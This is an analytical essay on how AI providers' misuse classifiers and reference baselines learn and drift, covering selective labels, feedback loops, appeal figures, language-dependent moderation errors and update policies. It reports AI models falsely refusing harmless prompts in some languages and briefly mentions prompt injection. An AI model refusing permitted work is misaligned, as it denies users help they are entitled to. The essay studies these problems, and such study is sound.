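Privacy arrangements also make the remaining data less representative. Anthropic developed its system of customer-held storage with more than 100 customers in fields including finance, healthcare, law and the public sector. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data retention. These fields have good reasons for confidentiality, but a reference set built from retained sessions will underrepresent them. A hospital's legitimate work could therefore keep looking unusual for years.

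One remedy, which Anthropic has not announced, would be for customers to run the old and new classifiers on their own stored sessions, have their staff judge the cases where the two disagree, and return only counts for each type of work. This would add fairly little to their workload, because customers already do any human review themselves by default under Anthropic's new system. The main difficulty is that customers have an interest in judging their own sessions legitimate. To check for this bias, the provider could mix in some test cases whose correct labels it already knows and see how the customers' reviewers judge them.

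## What flagged users teach the system, and what they cannot

A provider that judges its own records instead of relying on customers' reviewers still has a source of bias, because its past flags have shaped those records. A flagged user may appeal, reword the request or go to a competitor, and the provider then builds its next reference set from the traffic that remains.

### How flags shape the next reference set

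Suppose a new legitimate use makes up 10 of every 100 attempted sessions, and the detector blocks 6 of those 10 but none of the other 90. The new use then accounts for only 4 of the 94 sessions kept as data, or about 4.3%. An update based on this data would treat the new use as less than half as common as it is.

The new use's share of the data kept falls further if blocked users leave. If a quarter of the blocked sessions came from users who never return, there would be 8.5 attempts at the new use the next month, alongside the same 90 other sessions. At the same block rate, 3.4 would get through, or about 3.6% of the data kept. An analyst who looked only at accepted sessions might conclude that people were losing interest in the new use.

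The sessions the detector accepts are the ones that most resemble older use. In automated laboratory work, the accepted sessions might include those about scheduling and stock lists but none that name a pathogen. Adding them to the reference set would give the detector little information about the work it blocks. Users who reword their requests to avoid a flag, as some Fable 5 users said they did, distort the record further.

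The provider could count each accepted session of the new use 2.5 times (1/0.4), which restores its share to 10%. Survey statisticians often use weights like this. But to calculate the weight, the provider must already have recognised the new use and know its block rate. The weight also treats all the blocked sessions as legitimate, when some may have been misuse. Weighting fails if the detector blocks every session of some kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that these methods assume every case has some chance of entering the data, which is not true of cases that people always refuse.

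### Labels only for the cases that get through

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call the general difficulty selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem*, where their main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. The released defendants aren't a random sample, and the judge may have noticed things that aren't in the file, so an algorithm's record on released defendants can't show how it would do on everyone.

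*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. If an officer approved a loan that an algorithm would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But if the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. An AI provider lacks the same kind of evidence whenever it wants to loosen a classifier.

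Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a provider randomly assigns 1,000 flagged accounts to each of two reviewers. One restores 500 accounts and the other restores 300. Staff take the lenient reviewer's 500, remove the 200 that a new classifier ranks as riskiest, and compare later misuse among the remaining 300 and the strict reviewer's 300. If the classifier's group has less misuse, the classifier did better than the strict reviewer at the same level of leniency. Staff don't have to guess what the banned accounts would have done, because the comparison uses only restored accounts. Lakkaraju and colleagues demonstrated the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. It can't test a classifier that is more lenient than the most lenient reviewer.

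For such a classifier, the data can only give a range. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which D = 1 means that the present system refuses a case, and A = 0 means that the new one would accept it. With one present system, the range for the difference in their error costs has the width

(1 + c) × P(D = 1, A = 0)

where c is the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. In the earlier example of a silent run, the old classifier flagged 34,000 sessions a day that the new one would have accepted. Without any review, the number of harmful sessions among them could be anywhere from zero to 34,000. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by using a randomised trial of two present systems, but they can't close it without further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gets only partial answers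 when the decision-maker knows something that the algorithm doesn't.

An AI provider is better off than the lender or the court because it has the blocked request and can ask someone to read it, unless a privacy arrangement prevents this. Reading the request helps a lot when it is a single question, but less when an agent is involved. If a safeguard interrupts an agent's run, the reviewer sees only the beginning. It can be as hard to know whether the run would have ended in a repair or a break-in as it is to know whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. A reviewer's label is also an opinion about how a policy applies, whereas a loan default is a fact.

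### When past findings decide where to look

No provider can review everything, so staff may look where they found violations before. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the effect of this approach on police patrols, using one officer, two areas and an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

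If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run division of patrols is random and depends on the balls at the start, so the system never learns that the rates are equal. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the system eventually sends every patrol to the second area.

The loop can take a very long time to skew patrols heavily. If the areas start with equal records and the urn follows its average behaviour, the quieter area's records have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before the busier area gets nine patrols in ten. The loop is much faster when crime rates differ more or when the system discards old records. Both were true in a simulation of drug crime in Oakland, where each record had a 1% chance of being deleted every day. The busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. An AI provider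 that deletes its logs after 30 days also discards old records quickly.

Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, and including them reduced the error without removing it. Ensign and colleagues' correction discards discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If police spend 90% of their time in an area, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover there. With this change, the simulated patrols settled close to the correct shares. This was also true in simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, although its results remained noisy. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail if discovered and reported crimes don't both track the true crime rate.

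An AI provider would create the same loop if it assigned reviewers to segments by their number of past violations. Agentic accounts would get more reviewers, who would find more violations, which would bring in still more reviewers. The urn gains a ball only when the officer finds a crime, so searches that find none leave no record. A provider that also records the accounts it has reviewed and cleared can compare violation rates instead of counts. Two segments with equal rates will then look equal, which avoids the runaway loop as long as reviewers are equally strict with both.

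The choice of which accounts to monitor can distort estimates of abuse even without a feedback loop. *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) compares two rules for choosing accounts. Attacks on people's identity made up 1.94% of the labelled replies when the rule used counts and 18.01% when it used rates. The count-based list still contained more of these attacks, 281 against 174, because it covered fifteen times as many replies. Using either list to estimate how common each type of abuse was could give badly wrong results.

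Card fraud is closer to an AI provider's situation, because investigators work from a classifier's alerts. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million online payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day by phoning the cardholders to ask whether they had made the payments. Other labels come later, when cardholders dispute payments or when a set time passes and the system counts undisputed payments as genuine. The classifier's alerts therefore determine which recent payments get a label.

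A classifier trained only on the investigators' labels gave more precise alerts than one trained on all the labels together, but it was by far the worst at ranking payments in general, because it had learned to sort suspicious payments and had learned little about ordinary ones. Training separate classifiers on the investigators' labels and the delayed labels, then averaging their scores, also gave more precise alerts than pooling the labels. The same approach would be sensible for an AI provider, since its reviewed flags and its unreviewed traffic are evidence about different things.

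Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to remove the bias with weights, but the alerts got worse. The riskiest payments were the most likely to be checked, so the method gave them the least weight, although they were the most useful examples of fraud. The same method worked when the researchers drew the training examples at random from payments above €500. A provider can therefore trust weights more when a session's chance of being kept depends on something like its language than when it depends on how suspicious it looks.

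Card issuers can learn the truth from their customers more reliably than AI providers can. A cardholder usually knows whether they made a payment and has good reason to say so, whereas a customer flagged for misuse has good reason to deny it. Cardholders also often discover missed fraud when they read their statements, but someone who receives a phishing email doesn't know which model wrote it. If an AI provider counted every unflagged session as normal after a month, missed misuse would enter the reference set, and hardly anyone could dispute it.

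### Bans, appeals and overturned decisions

Appeals are the most visible feedback from people who think a provider has made a mistake. The first row below comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the others from later editions of the same figures. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned per appeal | Overturned per ban |
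|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more generously, or reversed one large batch of wrong bans. The totals fit any of these explanations, and Anthropic doesn't explain the increase where it reports them.

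The meaning of a ban may also have changed. Anthropic's August 2025 edition mentions only violations of the Usage Policy. By January 2026, Anthropic also listed violations of its terms of service and its supported regions policy. It is unclear whether the company started counting more bans or only described them more fully.

Both percentages are poor estimates of the share of bans that are wrong, though they are closer to that than to a false positive rate. Calculating a false positive rate requires the number of legitimate accounts, which these figures don't include.

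Appeals can't show how many bans were wrong, mainly because most banned users don't appeal. In early 2026, there was one appeal for about every 29 bans. Suppose that reviewers decided every appeal correctly. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes. If wrong bans were as common among those who didn't appeal as among those who did, it made about 1.2 million. People who know they broke the rules may be less likely to appeal, which would make the true number lower than 1.2 million. But legitimate users can also give up, especially as they have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual.

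Many bans are for fraud or an unsupported location and have nothing to do with unusual work. One person who opens thousands of fraudulent accounts adds thousands of bans to the total and may never appeal any of them. If Anthropic caught more of these people, the share of bans overturned would fall even if it treated real customers no better.

Reviewers make mistakes in both directions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 appeals come from users who did nothing wrong, and reviewers restore 80% of those users and 5% of the rest. They will restore 160 legitimate accounts and 40 that were rightly banned. The total of 200 equals the number of wrongful bans, but 40 legitimate users are still locked out. People in a new profession are especially likely to be among them, because their work may be as unfamiliar to the reviewer as to the classifier.

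These statistics also cover only bans. Most of the flags discussed so far led to a refusal or a fallback, so a biologist whose questions all went to a weaker model would not appear in the table.

### What other companies publish

OpenAI and Google publish fewer comparable figures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 child-safety reports and several hundred government requests for the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans, appeals or overturned decisions.

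OpenAI also reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to disclose how they moderate content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the accompanying tables count warnings as suspensions and may count several actions against one piece of content. Dividing successful complaints by suspensions therefore would not give the share of suspended users who were innocent.

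The law also requires indicators of accuracy. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 states that trained staff usually review the violations that lead to an account's termination and that a person handles each appeal. Its section on error rates reports that a new moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test. That is useful evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how often either model was wrong about real users.

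Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, and the company notes that the official templates don't always suit such a service. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers its very large platforms and search engines, so it is at best an indirect guide to how Google treats users of its AI models.

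Social networks and online shops provide much more data on appeals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that in the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of the complaints it resolved, TikTok in 46.2% and the clothing retailer SHEIN in 93.5%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but did not report their outcomes.

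Anthropic's 10.6% reversal rate is close to YouTube's, but that doesn't make the two companies equally accurate. Most of these complaints probably concern single posts or products, while Anthropic's concern whole accounts. The rate also depends on who complains. YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times for repeatedly filing baseless complaints, and a service that receives many such complaints will have a low reversal rate however good its original decisions were.

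Independent review often doesn't show whether a suspension was right either. Users in the EU can take a dispute to an outside body, and Maynard found that these bodies decided 85.5% of cases against the platform. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, made more than 10,000 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. But it complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in most disputes over suspended accounts, platforms don't supply the content it needs to judge the case. The user then wins by default, so many of these decisions reflect missing records, and the original suspension may have been right or wrong.

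### Learning more from the people flagged

A provider can improve appeals by giving users a specific reason for each flag. A pharmacist who learns that a question about lethal doses caused the flag can explain that it was part of their work, but one who receives a general notice about policy can only object without knowing what to explain. As with visible fallbacks, a specific reason also shows an attacker what to change. Naming the category and the time of the request, without quoting the words that triggered the classifier, would help most honest users and reveal less to attackers.

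Feedback buttons placed beside the blocked request produce many more reports than an appeals process does, and each report is tied to a particular decision. The reports are still a poor source of labels because attackers can submit them too. They also leave out people who have stopped using the product, and users who don't read the language of the interface may not notice the button. The reports are more useful for choosing which types of flag to review first. If 300 users of a pharmacy product object to the same type of flag in a week, and safety identifiers confirm that they are separate users, staff have good reason to start with that type.

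To find out how many flags are wrong, staff have to choose cases at random. Suppose a provider has flagged 1,000 accounts. Staff review a random 50 and find that 20 are legitimate, which suggests that 40% of all the flagged accounts are. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points, so between about 260 and 540 of the 1,000 users are probably legitimate. If four users had appealed successfully, the appeals alone would have suggested 0.4%. Even the low end of the random estimate is 65 times as high.

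At ten minutes per account, the 50 reviews would take a little over eight hours. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many reviews. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the reviewers' judgement.

A small random sample may contain nobody from a new profession. The provider can oversample small groups if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the flagged accounts belong to 900 programmers and 100 pharmacists, and staff review 30 from each group. They find 9 legitimate programmers (30%) and 24 legitimate pharmacists (80%). Pooling the reviews gives 55%, but pharmacists make up a tenth of the flagged accounts, so the correct overall estimate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35%. The provider also learns that most of the flagged pharmacists are legitimate, which it could not have learned from either overall figure.

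Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered random checks unrealistic for card fraud. Investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine, because each check would leave a riskier payment unchecked. This is a strong objection to sampling all traffic, since with fraud at 0.2%, five random checks a day would find one fraudulent payment about every 100 days. Sampling only flagged cases wastes less of reviewers' time, because many of them may be real misuse that somebody needs to review anyway. A provider could reserve a twentieth of its reviewers' time for these samples and leave the rest for the most dangerous cases.

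*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) collected 1.14 billion posts from the social network Bluesky and built a test set to test for missed misuse as well as false positives. The set includes random posts, posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, the 1,000 unlabelled posts most similar to those, and 1,000 posts from verified organisations, which are rarely harmful. The similar posts are a good place to find harmful posts that Bluesky missed, but only ones that resemble what it already catches. The organisations' posts probably make false positives look rarer than they are for ordinary people, who write less carefully.

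An AI provider could divide its unflagged sessions in a similar way. Suppose 100,000 of 10 million sessions score just below the threshold. Reviewers check 1,000 of these and find one case of misuse, which suggests about 100 in the group. They also check 1,000 of the other 9.9 million and find none. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of the 9.9 million, or nearly 30,000 sessions, could still be misuse. The first sample is useful for improving the classifier, but the second is far too small to show that the provider has found most of its misuse.

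A language model can label a much bigger sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a model does most of the labelling and trained staff check part of its work. The labels never lead to action against anyone, and the labelling model is separate from the models that enforce the rules. This keeps the measurements from changing the behaviour they measure. An AI provider could do the same for spam, but if the sample contained a serious attempt to make a weapon, the provider could hardly leave the account alone.

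Running a new detector silently also avoids part of the loop, because users have no reason to reword their requests or leave over a detector that restricts nobody. The provider pays for the extra computing and review, and misuse that only the new detector flags continues unless staff intervene. The old detector also keeps blocking people during the trial, so the work it has already driven away will still be missing from the results.

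To learn how a blocked agent run would have continued, the provider would have to let some runs proceed. For mild categories such as spam, it could let through a random 1% of the runs it would otherwise block and watch them closely, but this would be reckless for biological weapons. Falling back to a weaker model is a partial substitute, because the work continues and reviewers can follow where it leads, though the weaker model may fail at a task the stronger one would have finished.

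## The risks of updating too slowly and too fast

If a provider never lets blocked work through, it learns little about that work, so its definition of normal use changes little. This keeps out new professions as well as new kinds of misuse. A provider that updates readily lets in more of both.

### How early habits become the standard

Most of a reference set comes from the first large groups of customers. If they were mainly programmers writing in English, other people's work will look abnormal simply because it arrived later.

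Some groups are too small for their use ever to count as normal by frequency. Suppose a system accepts a new pattern once it makes up 1% of traffic. At 10 million sessions a day, that is 100,000 sessions. A profession with 20,000 members would produce only 40,000 sessions, or 0.4%, even if every member started two a day. If total traffic then doubled while the profession's use stayed the same, its share would fall to 0.2%, even further below the threshold.

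Classifiers can have the same trouble with rare but harmless language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) discusses HateCheck, a test containing hateful and harmless sentences that share an offensive word. The four systems in the original test almost always accepted harmless swearing, but they accepted only about 18% to 40% of sentences in which people used a slur for their own group with pride or affection. Sabadin and colleagues infer that training data contains enough harmless swearing for a system to learn it, but too few reclaimed slurs. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) had warned of this kind of effect, in which a model trained on one period's language makes it harder for people to change what a word means.

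Developers of self-driving cars also find that ordinary situations far outnumber rare ones in their data. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing what a car records based on what the dataset lacks. An AI provider could similarly seek out accepted examples from small groups instead of waiting for their share to grow.

### Uneven errors in moderation

Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. They measured how many harmless sentences resembling hate speech each system flagged, and how many hateful sentences without slurs or explicit insults it missed. The table gives results for three of the systems, all built on language models, in four of the languages. Each cell shows the share of harmless sentences flagged, then the share of hateful ones missed.

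| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, larger | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41% / 15% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Spanish | 49% / 19% | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% |
| Arabic | 43% / 50% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 23% / 72% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

All three systems flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed 40% to 77% of the hate speech in Hindi. A provider that counted only false positives would conclude that it served Hindi speakers best. Arabic had the highest false positive rate of all eleven languages with PolyGuard, and the second-highest miss rate.

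The larger Qwen3Guard model mainly improved hate speech detection in languages where the small one already performed better. In nine of the eleven languages, the probability of ranking a hateful sentence above a harmless one rose on average from 65% with the small model to 81% with the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%, barely better than guessing. Replacing an old classifier with a more capable one may therefore bring little or no improvement for speakers of some languages.

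The sentences were deliberately difficult, and the three systems are meant to judge requests to AI models, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems. Chance alone would produce some difference between languages. If ten languages each had a true error rate of 10% and 100 test sentences, the best and worst measured rates would differ by about nine percentage points on average. The gaps in missed hate for Arabic and Hindi are mostly much larger.

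Human labellers can introduce the same unevenness. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. When the researchers told human labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers called fewer of the African American English tweets offensive. A provider could give its reviewers similar context about an unfamiliar profession or language.

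AI models' refusals also vary by language, and the pattern differs between models. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused few harmless prompts in the South Asian languages it covered. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found the most false refusals in Spanish, though the test data differed between languages. English speakers can also face more refusals. GPT-5.2 refused neutral prompts, mostly about race or ethnicity, in English but not in Swahili. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the model had learned to react to particular English wording, since most safety training is in English. A rule that isn't updated can therefore be hardest on the group that supplied its data.

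### Whether people avoid permitted work

People who expect to be flagged may stop doing things they are allowed to do, which lawyers and social scientists call a chilling effect. The best-known evidence is Jon Penney's study of Wikipedia. According to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), views of articles about terrorist groups and their methods fell by nearly 30% after Edward Snowden's disclosures made US internet surveillance widely known, even though reading those articles was legal before and after. A comparison over time can't fully separate the effect of the disclosures from other changes in what people wanted to read.

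In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. They contacted participants 19 times over six weeks in 2023, each time randomly assigning whether each person saw an account of companies or governments collecting people's data. People felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details when they had seen more of these accounts than usual. However, participants who saw more accounts overall weren't reliably less comfortable than those who saw fewer, so the effect may be temporary. The study also measured comfort, and people can feel uneasy about a search and still make it.

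Other results are mixed. Festic and colleagues list a US experiment in which a notice about surveillance inhibited people but a notice about content moderation did not. If that carries over to AI, keeping a customer's records for 30 days could deter people more than an occasional flag does. They also list a study of German Facebook pages that found little sign of self-censorship after a law against online hate speech took effect.

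None of these experiments tested how people react to the monitoring of an AI model. The closest evidence comes from a handful of Fable 5 users who said they reworded their research requests, and some of them may have been joking. Unclear rules could make avoidance more likely. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear how providers' policies classify topics such as abortion where they are criminalized. A woman who can't tell whether a question is allowed has a reason not to ask it, and if she doesn't, the logs will contain no record of the question.

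### Learning from people the system has influenced

If users adapt to the rules and the provider then learns from their behaviour, the old rules can appear to have more support than they do. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, made a similar argument about beliefs. In their mathematical model, an AI model learns an estimate of some fact from its users, who in turn learn from the AI. Both sides mistake the other's view for independent evidence, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. The group becomes confident in a false answer if

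number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. With 100 users, it is enough for both to be slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. If the product is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in WildChat. By their main measure, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to narrow, or narrowed faster, after each of three updates to OpenAI's models. But over the whole year, the range shrank among GPT-4 users and grew among GPT-3.5 users. In a stricter analysis of individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to narrowing, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the narrowing occurred.

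The argument applies only partly to monitoring, because most users never see a reference set and so can't trust it the way they trust an answer. But a provider double counts in the same way if it blocks some kind of work and then treats the absence of that work as evidence that nobody wants to do it. The provider needs evidence that its own blocking hasn't shaped, such as interviews with laboratories that don't use its product.

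### Whether common use deserves acceptance

There is a reasonable case for defining normal use by its frequency. Frequency is easy to measure, doesn't require anyone to anticipate every profession's needs, and lets customers' habits override a company's assumptions about them. Most people are doing nothing wrong, so a habit that thousands of unconnected people share is usually harmless.

The number of sessions that follow a pattern doesn't directly show what share of them are misuse. Suppose 100,000 sessions follow one pattern and 1% of them are misuse, while 1,000 sessions follow another and 0.1% are misuse. A session in the common pattern is ten times as likely to be misuse, yet a rule based on frequency would accept that pattern first. Frequency is a good guide to which patterns staff should review first, because a mistake about a common pattern affects more people, but frequency alone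 shouldn't determine whether they accept a pattern.

The alternative is to define acceptable use by its purpose and likely harm. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about some chats. It could come from a stranger who wants to isolate the child or from a sibling planning a surprise present, and only the sender's identity and the rest of the conversation show which it is. Judging by purpose would also let a small profession's use count as acceptable from its first day, because the number of users wouldn't matter.

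Current classifiers are poor at this. Sabadin and colleagues compared the five systems with individual native speakers who judged the same sentences, and the systems did reliably worse in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. The researchers haven't shown that a system designed to judge purpose would do better, because suitable tests for grooming, coercion and scams don't exist yet. Such a system would also have to read more of each conversation, which would reduce privacy further.

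Even investigators sometimes can't establish a user's purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted several cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that could help someone develop weapons. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), the company couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. It acted because of the possible harm, and may have stopped honest scientists. A provider can therefore judge use by its purpose when context reveals it, but for the most dangerous work it will sometimes have to decide without knowing the purpose.

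### Normalisation of deviance

A provider that accepts too much usually does so gradually. Suppose reviewers repeatedly see customers compiling lists of home addresses, which the customers say are for marketing. The reviewers clear the first few cases after some thought and hear of no harm. They clear the next hundred quickly, and someone then adds an exception to stop the flags. If some of those customers were stalkers, the provider now treats what they did as normal use.

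The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called this sort of process the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers knew hot gas could get past the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. They made repairs, the shuttles kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. On January 28, 1986, Challenger took off at 36°F, although engineers had advised against launching below 53°F. It broke apart after 73 seconds, and all seven people aboard died.

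Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the managers' actions she had taken for violations were fully consistent with NASA's rules. People can follow every step of an approval procedure while their idea of acceptable risk changes, so the procedure alone is not enough protection. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, adds that knowledge was scattered among groups that did not share it. An AI provider could have the same problem if the staff who clear flags never hear from the investigators who find serious misuse.

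A run of good outcomes is also weaker evidence than it seems. Before the Challenger disaster, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but 24 successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 12%. None of those launches had been as cold as Challenger's last. An AI provider also learns of only some of the harm. If it learns of one harmful session in ten, 1,000 accepted sessions without a report are compatible with a harm rate as high as about 3%. The sessions may also come from an older model that couldn't have given much dangerous help.

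In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI model reads. Both writers worry that people will treat the absence of a famous disaster as proof of safety.

The comparison with the shuttle is limited because people who misuse AI models try to get past checks, and because a provider rarely sees what someone did with an answer, whereas engineers could examine the boosters after a flight. The word "deviance" also implies that the original standard was right, but many restrictions on AI models are deliberately wide safety margins, so departing from them may correct a mistake. PSNet likens Vaughan's idea to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what people are used to, which could equally lead staff to keep an outdated restriction.

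### Limiting how far anyone can move a baseline

Someone who controls enough of a self-updating baseline's training data can also shift the baseline on purpose. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) and *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) show this for detectors on computer networks and present defences.

Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that stores the average of past normal traffic and flags anything more than a set distance from it. If the detector never discards old data, the effort an attacker needs to move the average grows exponentially with the size of the move, but legitimate change can hardly move it either. A detector that keeps a limited amount of data adapts much better, but without further limits it is also much easier to manipulate.

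The main defence is a cap on each source's share of the new data. If a source supplies at most a fraction ν, the most it can move the average, in expectation, is

ν / (1 − ν) × the flagging distance

however long it continues. A 5% cap limits the move to about 5.3% of the flagging distance. In tests with real web traffic and 20 known exploits, an attacker would have needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit, so that cap would have stopped all of them.

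A cap works only if the provider can tell which accounts belong together. A limit on each account would have done little against the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns. A cap can also hurt honest users. If one hospital group accounts for 30% of the sessions in a new pharmacy segment, the baseline takes longer to reflect what pharmacists do under a 5% cap.

Kloft and Laskov also recommend holding new data back for a period, such as a day, and pausing updates if false positives rise too far. Their detector normally flagged 0.1% of harmless traffic, and they suggest a limit of 0.5%. For an AI provider, this limit could easily stop updates when they are most needed, because false positives also rise when a new legitimate use arrives. A pause should therefore prompt a quick human review, after which staff either resume the updates or discard the suspect data.

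Rubinstein and colleagues defended a different detector with robust statistics, which change less when a few values are extreme. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) report in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that the robust version resisted manipulation and had a much lower false positive rate under attack than the original. The median is a simple robust statistic. If nine accounts each average 20 tool calls per session and a tenth account averages 2,000, the mean is 218 but the median is still 20. But the median would also be 20 if four of the ten accounts belonged to biologists whose legitimate agents made 200 calls per session and the other six averaged 20. A statistic that barely responds to a small group of attackers will also barely respond to a small profession, unless people have reviewed that profession and given it its own baseline.

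### Choosing an update policy

How cautious to be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a request is misuse, H the harm that blocking it would prevent, and C the cost of blocking a legitimate request. Blocking does more good than harm when

p > C / (C + H)

If misuse would do four times as much harm as a wrong flag, as might be true of spam, the provider should block only when misuse is more than 20% likely. If it would do a million times as much harm, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify blocking. Nobody can estimate the harm of a rare catastrophe precisely, but even a rough figure supports much stricter rules for biological weapons than for spam.

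H includes only the harm that blocking would prevent, so it is small if any other model would give the same help. C can vary just as much. A student loses little if the fallback answers well enough, but a refusal could seriously harm a hospital whose security team is in the middle of stopping an attack.

A provider can set strict safeguards at launch and loosen them later. This policy works best when the provider doesn't yet know what a new model can do and a mistake would be irreversible. Anthropic followed it with Fable 5's biology safeguards, which it loosened in August 2026. The main objection is that strictness suppresses the evidence the provider needs to loosen the safeguards. Students asking about proteins complained loudly, but people in a small profession might give up without complaining, and then nothing would prompt the provider to reconsider.

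Under a permissive approach with later enforcement, the provider allows new uses and acts against accounts that turn out to be misusing the model. Honest customers face few interruptions, and reviewers can judge finished work instead of guessing where it will lead. This suits spam and other limited harms. But enforcement may come too late, after harm that a ban can't undo. Sabadin and colleagues cite an independent assessment, commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Late enforcement also gives misuse time to enter the reference set.

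A provider can use fixed rules for severe harms and adaptive baselines for everything else. No amount of traffic can then make weapons development look normal, and the system can still learn how pharmacists or Hindi speakers work. This is probably the best general arrangement, but it depends heavily on what the fixed rules cover. If the rule on "biological weapons" covers most of biology in practice, the system can't adapt as legitimate work in biology changes.

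If every restriction has an expiry date, not just the emergency ones, groups too small to attract attention can get a review without campaigning for it. However, busy staff may renew everything without thought or let an important safeguard lapse. For mild harms, the restriction can end automatically unless someone renews it. For severe harms, the expiry date should only trigger a review, and the restriction should stay in force until staff decide.

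| | A wrong flag costs little | A wrong flag costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited harm** | Adaptive baseline, with restrictions that lapse automatically | Permissive, with later enforcement |
| **Severe harm** | Strict rule with a fallback | Strict rule with verified access, fast human review and a fixed review date |

A provider that blocks vaccine research during an outbreak could delay a vaccine, and one that approves requests too easily could help someone spread the next disease. Verified access makes the decision easier when a request comes from an established laboratory, but an unknown researcher would still have to wait for a reviewer who understands virology to read the request.
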